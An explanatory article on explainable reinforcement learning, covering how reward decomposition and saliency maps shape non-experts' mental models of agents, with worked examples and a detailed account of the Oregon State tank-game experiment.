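# How explanations of a reinforcement learning agent's preferences shape users' mental models, and whether one method suits every task

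## Reinforcement learning agents and users' mental models of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Researchers have trained agents to play strategy games, drive simulated cars and control robots. The stronger agents usually store what they have learned in a neural network, whose numbers nobody can read as a set of rules. Research on explainable reinforcement learning develops ways to make such agents understandable to people. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from this field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreed way of sorting them. A narrower line of work tests whether explanations give ordinary people a correct picture of the agent, especially of which goals it prioritizes when they conflict.

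### From rewards to preferences

A cleaning robot stands in a corridor, with a crumb one step to its left and a spill three steps to its right. The *state* is the information the robot has at a given moment, which includes where it stands and what is still dirty. An *action* is a move it can make, here a step left or right. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns points, in this case 1 for reaching a crumb and 5 for reaching a spill. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

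Designers usually make later rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1, once for every step after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a spill that the robot reaches on its third step is worth 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 points.

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of an action, or its *Q-value*, as the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the policy from then on. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. If the robot steps left, it gets the crumb at once and reaches the spill four steps later, for a return of 1 + 5 × 0.9⁴. If it heads right, it gets the spill on the third step and the crumb on the seventh, for a return of 5 × 0.9² + 0.9⁶.

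| Discount factor | Q-value of stepping left | Q-value of stepping right | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.28 | 4.58 | right, to the spill |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.27 | left, to the crumb |

The reward numbers are the same in both rows, and the robot's first move is different.

A real agent has no map from which to work out these sums. It estimates them from experience, for instance by Q-learning, which revises an estimate after every step:

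Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *s* and *a* are the state and the action, *r* is the reward that followed, γ is the discount factor and *s′* is the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward plus the best discounted estimate for the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the newer one. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first step left, which earns 1 point, raises the estimate for "left" to 0.1. Many repetitions bring it close to 4.28. When there are too many states to list, a neural network approximates the Q-values.

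Suppose the robot is now in a room with 100 crumbs and 2 spills. Someone who reads the reward function sees 5 points for a spill and 1 for a crumb, and concludes that the robot prioritizes spills. But the crumbs are worth 100 points in total and the spills only 10, and there is nearly always a crumb closer by. The trained robot therefore spends its time on crumbs, though neither it nor the reward function is faulty. What an agent ends up prioritizing, its *learned preference*, depends on the points for each kind of reward, how often that reward is available, and how long it takes to reach. The reward function contains only the points. The preference can also vary with location, so the same robot may well turn aside for a spill right next to it.

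Q-values bring an observer closer to the learned preference. However, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that comparing two Q-values shows which action the agent rates higher and by how much, but not the costs and benefits behind the rating. Reward decomposition shows these by learning a separate Q-value for each type of reward. For the robot, it shows that the total of 4.58 consists of 4.05 from the spill and 0.53 from the crumb.

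### Testing a mental model

A person who watches a robot for an afternoon forms some idea of how it works, called a *mental model*. Anderson and colleagues describe a good mental model as one that enables a person to understand the system's behaviour, and a very good one as one that enables them to predict it. Even a crude model can be useful. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) give the example of a novice who thinks a computer remembers typed text only after someone presses "save". The novice knows almost nothing about computers but still predicts correctly that switching the machine off loses unsaved work. Kulesza and colleagues call knowing how to use a thing a functional model, and knowing how and why it works a structural model. A question about an agent's preferences calls for a structural model.

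Experimenters can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. One approach is to ask people to describe the agent in their own words and grade the answers. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements a participant made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest breaking an expert's explanation into parts and counting how many of them appear in the user's. In their example, a three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. Descriptions provide rich data, but grading them is slow and depends on someone's judgement of what counts as correct.

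The other approach is to show people a state and ask what the agent will do next. This is quicker, and their predictions can be checked against the agent's actual move. *Action prediction* has become a standard measure: *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) treats users' success at predicting an AI's behaviour as a measure of their mental model, and therefore of the explanation behind it. Its weakness is that people can guess correctly, since a person who chooses blindly among four actions is right a quarter of the time. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want each prediction to come with a confidence rating and a written justification, and they ask researchers to give a clear rationale for the cases they pick. The choice of cases matters a great deal. If the corridor contained only a crumb, everyone would predict the robot's move correctly, whether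 or not they understood the robot.

Different tests of a user's mental model can disagree. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which operators ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. They recommend using more than one method. They also warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which is a reason to distrust the simplest method, asking users whether they understand. Yet the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found that few studies looked at mental models directly, and that those few used self-reports or interviews after the experiment.

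Explanations also take effort to absorb. Researchers usually measure this *workload* with the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire. According to NASA, people rate a task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration), and a weighted average gives the overall score. Some studies have used the index as an indirect measure of mental models, but it is a weak one, because people can hold a wrong idea with little effort. Anderson and colleagues treat the work of solving the problem and learning from the explanation as necessary, and distinguish it from extraneous load, such as searching for the relevant part of a display.

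Experimenters mostly compare groups with significance tests. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the explanation made no difference, and by convention a value below .05 counts as significant. It does not measure how large or important the gap is, and a small study can easily miss a real one. When Hoffman and colleagues tested a questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations, eight volunteers gave deliberately good explanations an average score of 42.75 and deliberately bad ones 30.00. The gap was wide, but with so few people it reached only p < .08.

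### Local and global, input and output

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision in one state, such as why the robot turned right just now. A *global* explanation describes the agent's behaviour as a whole, for example that it mostly clears crumbs. Policy summaries, which are small sets of selected clips or states, are global explanations. Saulières adds an intermediate level, which explains a particular sequence of interactions. Some researchers, including Anderson and colleagues, explain single decisions and expect people to work out the agent's overall behaviour themselves. However, the decisions a person happens to see may be unrepresentative, as when a robot is filmed on the one occasion it stood beside a spill.

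Explanations also differ in which part of a decision they explain. Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who worked on context-aware software (programs that respond to sensor readings), sorted explanations by the question a user might ask. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) restates Lim and Dey's list for machine learning. The list includes inputs (what information the system is using), outputs (what it concluded and what else it could have concluded), certainty, and questions such as why, why not and what if.

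Anderson and colleagues place two common displays for agents on this list. A *saliency map*, a picture that marks which parts of the input most affect the agent's output, is an input explanation. *Reward bars*, which chart the separate Q-values from reward decomposition, are an output explanation. For the corridor robot, a saliency map might highlight the spill. This would show the viewer that the spill affects the decision, but not whether the robot is heading for it or avoiding it. Reward bars would show that most of the value of going right is spill reward, but not which thing in the corridor the robot had detected. Each display leaves out something the other supplies, which is a reason to show both.

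### What researchers expected

The argument for showing users more came from a study of software that did not use reinforcement learning. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight songs each, with paper sheets that explained the choices. The sheets varied in *soundness*, the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system, and in *completeness*, the extent to which the explanation covers all of the system. The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, which are chains of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest sheets described that process, less sound ones showed a single tree that imitated it, and the least sound showed a test on one feature. To make the sheets more complete, the researchers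 showed more of the similar listeners behind each choice and added a certainty figure and a flow chart of the whole system.

The researchers had expected the middle version of the song sheets to work best, but people with the soundest and most complete sheets took three of the four highest scores, while most of the middle group scored near the bottom. Some of the worst mental models came from people whose sheets were sound but incomplete. The detailed song sheets seem to have taken up people's attention: those who had them consulted the flow chart or overview about half as often as those with the least sound sheets, and voiced roughly twice as many doubts and questions as the other participants. All 17 participants at some point assumed the recommender had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice. With four or five people in each group, these observations are only preliminary.

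In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) turned the findings into three design rules: explanations should be sound, be complete and not overwhelm the user. Simplifying an explanation to meet the third rule can break the other two. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound, and explaining only 10 of a model's 10,000 features is incomplete. One solution they propose is to choose a model simple enough to explain in full. Their prototype, which sorted hockey messages from baseball messages, began with only 10 words as evidence.

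In a 30-minute experiment, 40 people used the prototype with explanations and tools for correcting it, and 37 used a version with neither. The first group scored 52% higher on a test of their mental models (p < .001), and the Task Load Index showed no detectable difference in workload. But because the first group had both explanations and correction tools, the experiment cannot separate their effects. That group could also see a chart of important words during the test, and much of their advantage came from identifying keywords. In addition, the developer of a game-playing agent can seldom replace its neural network with a ten-word model.

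Overload may depend on how the detail is presented as well as how much there is. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a later study of a different type of explanation, people who opened the detail step by step took in far more content than people who read a summary, but reported similar mental load. People who got all the detail at once were overloaded.

In December 2018, Hoffman and colleagues turned the general expectation into a testable hypothesis that good explanations that satisfy users lead to good mental models, which in turn lead to appropriate trust and better performance. They define goodness as what independent researchers can judge in advance with a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision, and satisfaction as the user's own judgment after working with the system. If the hypothesis held everywhere, a developer could perfect one type of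 explanation and reuse it for any agent.

Hoffman and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in the same report. They hold that explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements, and that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. Lim and colleagues report that in Lim and Dey's later studies, users preferred different explanations even for the same task. To learn how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some used the "what if" explanation, while others acted out the situation and then read the "why" explanation. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose matching the level of detail to the reader's expertise, though they present a design framework, not an experiment.

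The best way to explain a reinforcement learning agent may depend on the environment, the task and the person. An agent with two types of reward needs two bars in its chart, but one with twenty may need a different display. Knowing that a cleaning robot mostly clears crumbs would help a buyer whose kitchen often has spills, but it would be of little use to someone who has to predict the robot's next move. An experiment with one game, one test and one group of people can show which explanation works best in that setting, but not whether it would work best in others.

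## Splitting an agent's expected reward into parts, 2017–2019

Reward decomposition, the method behind reward bars, began as a way to make agents learn faster. In some games the Q-values depend on so many things that a neural network learns them slowly or not at all. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed splitting the reward function into smaller ones and learning separate Q-values for each. The agent adds up the separate Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum.

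They first tried this on a 10 × 10 grid with five pieces of fruit. The ordinary Q-value depends on the agent's position and all the remaining fruit, but the Q-value for a single piece depends only on the agent's position and whether that piece is still there, so it is much easier to learn. With the same network, the agent with split rewards learned clearly better than the ordinary one. They then gave every pellet, ghost and fruit in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man its own reward function. Their agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

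Separate Q-values also preserve information that a single total loses. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used them to explain an agent's choices in a game with fruit to collect and a penalty for lightning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) extended the idea by comparing two actions component by component.

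To help the agent learn, Van Seijen and colleagues wanted each part of the reward to depend on as few features of the game as possible, but an explanation needs parts that mean something to a person. A chart with a bar for each of the more than 150 objects in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, would not help users.

### Why the parts add up

Take a driving game that gives points for speed, for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane. Each type of points is a reward component, and R_c stands for the points from component c. The component Q-value, Q_c(s, a), is a Q-value that counts only those points. The component Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

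Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σ_c R_c(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ_c E[Σₜ γᵗ R_c(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The first expression defines the Q-value, where E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy and γᵗ discounts the reward at step *t*. The second replaces each reward with the sum of its components. The third averages each component's discounted rewards separately and then adds the averages. This is valid because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the components affect one another, as when driving faster leads to more lane changes. Each of these averages is Q_c by definition.

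MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same result for components with different weights. The derivation takes every average over the same policy. The cleaning robot's 4.05 for the spill and 0.53 for the crumb add up to 4.58 because both are calculated for the same walk, right to the spill and then back to the crumb. If they were calculated for different walks, no robot could earn their sum.

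### Learning the parts

Anderson and colleagues trained their agent with a decomposed version of SARSA, a learning rule that takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After every move it revises the estimate for each component:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

- Q_c(s, a) on the right is the old estimate for component c.
- R_c(s, a) is the number of points of that type that the move has just earned.
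- Q_c(s′, a′) is the current estimate of the points of that type still to come, where a′ is the action the agent takes in the new state s′.
- As in Q-learning, α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The value in brackets is called the target.

Suppose a car stays in its lane and earns 1 point for speed, and the old speed estimates for this action and the next action, a′, are both 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 2.08. The estimates for lane changes and the right-hand lane move toward their own targets, but all three use the same a′, so they apply to the same way of driving.

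A neural network can produce these estimates in separate groups of outputs, called *heads*, with one head per component. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used such a network for their driving agents. It takes in 25 numbers that describe the state, passes them through two layers of 256 units, and feeds the result to three heads. Each head outputs five Q-values, one for each move (left, right, faster, slower or no change). The agent adds the three Q-values for each move and makes the move with the largest total. Anderson and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each type of reward.

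### Reading the bars

Suppose the car must choose between keeping its lane and changing it, and the heads give these values:

| Component | Keep lane | Change lane | Keep minus change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Lane change | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Right lane | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | +1 |

The car keeps its lane because that option scores 1 higher. Each number is an expected total over the future, not just the reward for the next move. The 4 for speed, for example, is all the speed reward the agent expects if it changes lane now, with later rewards discounted as usual.

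Juozapaitis and colleagues call the differences in the last column a *reward difference explanation*. For agents with many components, they also define a shorter version, the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has two sets of reasons. The positive set is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than the sum of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 2 + 3 = 5, so the positive set contains only the right lane's advantage of 6.

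The negative set shows why the positive set can't be any smaller. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the advantages left in the positive set after the smallest one is removed. In the lane example, removing the right-lane advantage leaves nothing, so the sum is 0 and either disadvantage would be enough. The definition selects the larger one, the 3 points for changing lanes.

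The short explanation is therefore that the car keeps its lane for the right-lane points (+6), although it loses lane-change points (−3). This is true but omits the loss of speed, so a reader who subtracts 3 from 6 will think the decision was clearer than it was.

The negative set is more informative when no single advantage outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose keeping the lane had advantages of 4, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 5 and 1. The disadvantages total 6, so the positive set needs both the 4 and the 3. Without the 3, the disadvantage of 5 would outweigh the remaining 4, so the negative set contains the 5. When an action is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty.

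A tall bar does not necessarily affect the decision. If the car expected 20 points for safety from either action, safety would be the tallest bar for both, but the difference would still be 0. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's *influence* by how much the agent's preferred action changes without it. By this measure, only the right-lane component influences the choice in the example. Without it, the totals become 2 for staying and 7 for changing lane, so the car changes lane. Without speed they are 6 and 3, and without lane changes 8 and 4, so the car stays in both cases.

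The influence of each part of the reward can also vary from moment to moment. In one run of MacGlashan and colleagues' simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward dominated except at two points. At the first, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and the penalty for falling dominated instead.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used the differences to examine an agent for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The agent also gets *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide learning, such as those for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. In a state near the pad, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most, the agent's choice depended mainly on speed and distance, and the crash penalty had little effect. They found the same pattern at most other decisions. Someone who knew only about the 100-point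 bonus and penalty would have misunderstood the agent's preferences.

### Whether the bars are faithful

Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars are more trustworthy than saliency maps. Researchers compute a saliency map after training, and it may misrepresent what the network has learned. The agent learns the values in reward bars during training and uses them to choose its actions. The bars explain the choice correctly, because the agent takes the action with the largest total and the bars are the parts of that total. But people also read a bar as a forecast of the points the agent will earn, and its accuracy as a forecast depends on how the heads learned.

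In the best-known version of van Seijen and colleagues' method, each head learns separately by Q-learning. The target for head c is R_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′), where the maximum is over that head's own Q-values. Each head therefore learns the return an agent would get if it pursued that component alone.

Suppose a Pacman agent, with no discounting, is one step from a fork with 10 points of pills to the left, 10 points of ghosts to the right, and no way back. The pill head and the ghost head each assign 10 to stepping up to the fork, because an agent that pursued only pills would then turn left and one that pursued only ghosts would turn right. These values add up to 20, but the agent can get only 10. It would therefore choose the fork over a path with 15 points of pills and end up with less.

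Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the sum was "generally not consistent", meaning that an agent following it may not behave optimally. They accepted this in exchange for faster learning.

The error does not always show in the agent's behaviour. In the corridor, a separately trained crumb head would value a step to the right at 0.9² = 0.81, because a robot that pursued only the crumb would turn back at once and reach it on the third step. The real robot reaches the crumb on the seventh step, when it is worth 0.53, so the crumb bar would be about 50% too tall. The bars for going right would add up to 4.86 instead of 4.58, but the robot would still go right.

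In other cases the agent gets stuck. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a choice like the one at the fork, except that the agent can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning either way is worth 10, but waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, because each head's value is calculated as if the agent will go that head's way on the next step. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent waits forever. The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruit and two ghosts, where the agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4 it played nearly optimally, but when the rewards had random noise it performed worse than an agent whose heads shared one policy.

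Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the accuracy of the bars in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true component values. The separately trained heads were far off, while two versions with a shared next action ended with almost no error. In the cell just below the treasure, the agent with separate heads kept walking into a wall. The bars showed that its gold head credited every move except taking the treasure with gold the agent could still collect elsewhere, because taking the treasure would end the game.

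The solution is to use the same next action for every head. Published versions differ in how they choose it, and so in whose future the bars describe:

| Version | Next action used in the update | What the bars describe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads (van Seijen and colleagues, Septon and colleagues) | Each head's own best action | Several imaginary agents, each pursuing one component |
| Random-policy heads (van Seijen and colleagues) | The average over all actions | An agent that moves at random |
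| Decomposed SARSA (Anderson and colleagues) | The action the agent takes during training | The agent while it still tries random moves |
| Decomposed Q-learning (Juozapaitis and colleagues) | The action with the largest total | The trained agent |
| "Empathic" planning (Laroche and colleagues) | The action with the largest total | The trained agent, if every head sees the full state |
| SAC-D (MacGlashan and colleagues) | An action from the agent's single policy | The trained agent |

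The random-policy heads add up correctly, and van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent relied on values of this type. However, these values poorly predict what a competent agent will earn. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent with such values would avoid crossing a bridge, because one moving at random would probably fall off.

Decomposed SARSA has a milder form of the same problem. Anderson and colleagues lowered the share of random moves during training from 90% to 10%, so near a cliff the bars would still include penalties for slips that the finished agent doesn't make. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that cutting random moves further doesn't solve this, because good explanations also need accurate values for actions the agent rarely takes.

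Their own version, decomposed Q-learning, finds the action with the largest total in the new state, then moves every head toward R_c plus its own discounted value for that action. At the fork this gives 10 for one component and 0 for the other. They prove that each component converges to its correct value under the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof covers values in a table, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

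Septon and colleagues write that they updated each head individually, so their bars could be too high. In their driving game, a car cannot keep changing lanes and also stay in the right-hand lane, and separate heads handle this type of conflict badly. They checked that splitting the reward had not harmed the agent, which averaged 39 points with separate heads and 38 without. But as the corridor example shows, a normal score does not mean the bars are accurate.

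Even with a shared next action, a network can learn wrong values. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their lander's estimates for the crash component sometimes rose above 0, although a crash can only reduce the score. Forcing the estimates to stay negative made them easier to interpret without changing how well the agent learned. Anderson and colleagues' agent overestimated harm to its friends. Because an agent acts on its learned values even when they are wrong, its bars can accurately explain a decision while mispredicting the rewards that follow.

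### What the method needs

The reward function has to be a sum of separate components. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, since each component can be a complicated function and all eight environments in their benchmark already computed rewards this way. But a game that only gives one point for a win has no separate components to split. Users must also be able to understand the components. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided Lunar Lander's shaping reward into the craft's angle, leg contact with the ground, distance from the pad and speed. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they have in mind and splitting the reward function to match.

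The agent also has to use Q-values, or something close to them, in its decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues extended the method to actor-critic agents, which have a separate policy network that learns from the Q-values. They warn that the link between Q-values and decisions is weaker when a policy learns directly from the rewards it has collected. Learning several values is harder than learning one. Their simplest version performed significantly worse than the ordinary agent, and they had to change the training procedure to match the ordinary agent's performance.

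The agent normally has to learn the components from the start, because training that combines them leaves only the total, and a Q-value of 8 could be 2 + 0 + 6 or 4 + 3 + 1. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves a related limit, that nobody can recover the future states an agent expects from its ordinary Q-values alone.

Some methods produce reward bars for an agent that is already trained. *CrystalBox* (2023) describes recording the agent in action and training a second model to predict each component of its future rewards. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, have a language model rewrite the reward code to report each component separately, then simulate what happens after an action. Their method needs a simulator, which is not always available. These bars can be good forecasts, but the agent does not use them to choose actions, so Septon and colleagues' argument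 for trusting reward bars does not apply.

Standard bars also omit the timing of rewards, so 6 points soon and a larger sum much later can look the same. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by splitting each component further by time step. And the bars describe only the current policy. A designer can double the weight on speed and recalculate every total, but MacGlashan and colleagues caution that this does not show how the agent would drive after retraining with that weight.

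## The first controlled comparison of saliency maps and reward bars, 2018–2020

Saliency maps were already a common way to explain game-playing agents, and there was some evidence that people could use them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants watched two agents play Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. One agent had learned to rely on "hint pixels", extra dots the researchers had added to the screen. After an ordinary video, 67.7% of participants thought this agent relied mainly on the ball, and the same percentage named the hint pixels after watching the video with saliency maps. The maps helped people spot the worse agent, but the experiment did not test whether they could describe an agent's reasoning or predict its moves.

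Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars in an experiment at Oregon State University in September and October 2018. The 124 participants had no AI training. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported the main results, and Anderson and colleagues published a longer analysis in 2020.

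### A game with four choices

The researchers wanted everyone to judge the same decisions. That is hard in a commercial strategy game such as StarCraft II, which has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions and so much going on that viewers miss important events. The researchers therefore built their own small game, in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant contains one object: a big or small fort, a city, a town or another tank. Black objects are enemies and white ones are friends.

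At every decision the agent must attack one of the four objects. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming friends. After destroying its target, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when the tank dies. A big fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank, so a large gain now can mean fewer chances to score later. At the first decision, the agent earned 21 points for damaging its target and 100 for destroying it.

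The agent learned by decomposed SARSA over 30,000 practice games. Its reward function had six components, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. With six components and four possible targets, the full chart had 24 bars.

### Altering one object at a time

Some earlier saliency maps marked individual pixels, which can leave a vague highlight over part of the screen. The method in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead removed a whole object from the screen, ran the network again and recorded the change in the Q-value. If the Q-value rose, the map marked the object as bad for the agent. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people could match such maps to the Pacman clips they came from.

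Anderson and colleagues also changed one object at a time, but they altered its properties separately and made a map for each:

| Map | Change to the object |
|---|---|
| Health | Raise and lower its health by 30%, and keep the larger effect |
| Tank | Remove it, if it is a tank |
| Size | Make a big object small, or a small one big |
| City or fort | Turn a city into a fort, or a fort into a city |
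| Friend or enemy | Switch its side |

For each change, they fed the altered game state to the network and compared the new Q-value with the original. The absolute difference set the brightness of the map at that object's position, on a scale from black through red, orange and yellow to white. Every reward component had its own network, so they could make five maps for each bar.

Suppose the network expects 30 points of fort damage from attacking a big enemy fort, and 18 after the researchers make the fort small. The size of this fort has a saliency of 12. The researchers calculated brightness by dividing the saliency by the largest saliency they had found for the same property and component across 16,855 games. If that maximum was 24, the fort appears at half brightness on the size map.

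Taking the absolute difference removes the direction of the effect, and dividing by a separate maximum for each property makes it hard to compare effect sizes across maps. If health never changed the value by more than 6 points, a 6-point health effect would appear white, while the 12-point size effect above would appear only half as bright. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent gave more weight to health.

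A saliency map can also stay much the same when behavior changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), researchers altered the score displayed on the screen of the game Amidar while an agent played. The alterations harmed the agent's play to different degrees but produced similar maps.

### The participants and their task

The researchers recruited students from 208 survey respondents, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Each session had one to six people and lasted about two hours, and everyone received $20. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of the four groups.

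| Group | People | Display after each decision | Engineering students | At least 10 hours of strategy games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31 | The agent's move and the score | 39% | 84% |
| Maps | 31 | The same, plus one row of saliency maps | 39% | 68% |
| Bars | 32 | The same, plus reward bars | 59% | 75% |
| Both | 30 | The same, plus reward bars and up to four rows of maps | 66% | 87% |

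After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through 14 decisions. At each one, they saw only the game map and the score, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's move and the explanation for it, so the explanation could help only with later predictions. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

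After the last decision, they described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric built around four basic concepts, worth 25 points each. They split the fourth, a preference for big and healthy targets, into two halves. The main entries were:

| What the participant wrote about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It follows a consistent rule | +25 |
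| It tries to maximize its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | +25 |
| It prefers big targets | +12.5 |
| It prefers targets with more health | +12.5 |
| It neglects enemy tanks, or does little to protect friends | +10 |
| It is afraid of living too long | +10 |
| It plans for the future | +5 |
| It becomes reckless when it is about to die | +5 |
| It protects its friends | −5 |
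| It picks off weak targets | −5 |
| It tries to preserve its own tank | −15 |
| It has some other goal, such as attacking the nearest object | −15 |

Someone who wrote that the agent always attacks the biggest enemy to get the most points, but tries to stay alive, would earn 25 + 25 + 25 + 12.5 − 15 = 72.5. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, scored a fifth of the answers independently and agreed on 90.2% of the coding. One of them then scored the rest. Changing the size of the small bonuses and deductions had little effect on how the groups compared.

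### Who described the agent best

The group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = .005). The published figures imply a gap of about 23 points, a little less than the value of one basic concept. Scores varied widely within groups, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. Neither display alone produced a significant gain over no explanation, though the groups were small.

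To estimate what each display contributed, Anderson and colleagues then pooled the groups. The 62 people who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the 62 who had not (p = .012). The 61 people who had seen maps scored higher than the 63 who had not, but this difference missed the usual significance threshold (p = .086). The two comparisons are not independent, because the group that saw both displays counts among the viewers in each. The researchers concluded that each display brought its own strengths, but the evidence is clearly better for the bars.

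Much of the benefit of the reward bars came from one concept, that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the participants who saw bars, 36 (58%) wrote this, compared with 10 (16%) of those who did not. This gave the people with bars an average lead of about 10 points from this item alone. They may have learned the concept by studying how the bars added up, as some of their answers suggest. But the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some may have repeated what they were told.

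The displays also seemed to draw attention to different details. Nine of the 13 people who noticed that the agent looked ahead had seen reward bars, and ten of the 15 who noticed that it became reckless when it was about to die had seen saliency maps. These splits are weak evidence, because splits at least that favourable would occur about 13% and 15% of the time, respectively, even if the displays made no difference.

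### The agent's fear of harming its friends

The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option, yet its reward bars often showed large predicted losses from harm to friends, even for attacks on enemies. The researchers called this flaw in the agent's values paranoia and traced it to SARSA.

SARSA's estimates include the effects of the random moves the agent makes during training. Suppose every map contains one enemy and three friends, attacking a friend loses 100 points, and the agent moves at random 10% of the time. At each decision it has a 0.1 × ¾ = 7.5% chance of hitting a friend, an expected loss of 7.5 points. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, the losses from all later decisions add up to 7.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 67.5 points if the tank never dies. The bar for attacking the enemy would include that loss. After training, the random moves and the losses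 they cause stop, but the agent still chooses by the old estimates.

Such an agent treats survival as a risk, because every further map is another chance to hurt a friend. The participant with the highest score worked this out from the reward bars and saliency maps, writing that the agent had come to value its own destruction and therefore attacked the biggest, healthiest base to take the most damage. A reader of the reward function would not expect this preference, because it came from the training procedure and no component of the function gives points for dying.

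Only eight people described the fear, and all eight had seen bars. If bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250. The bars evidently made the flaw visible, but 54 of the 62 people who saw them did not report it. Users need to notice this kind of flaw to judge whether an agent is safe to rely on.

### Who predicted the next move

No group was consistently the best at action prediction, and no group improved over the 14 decisions.

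| Decisions | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy choices | At least 75% of the group with neither display were right |
| 6, 9, 11 | No common feature reported | The group with neither did best, the group with both did worst |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest | No group beat blind guessing (25%); the group with both did best |
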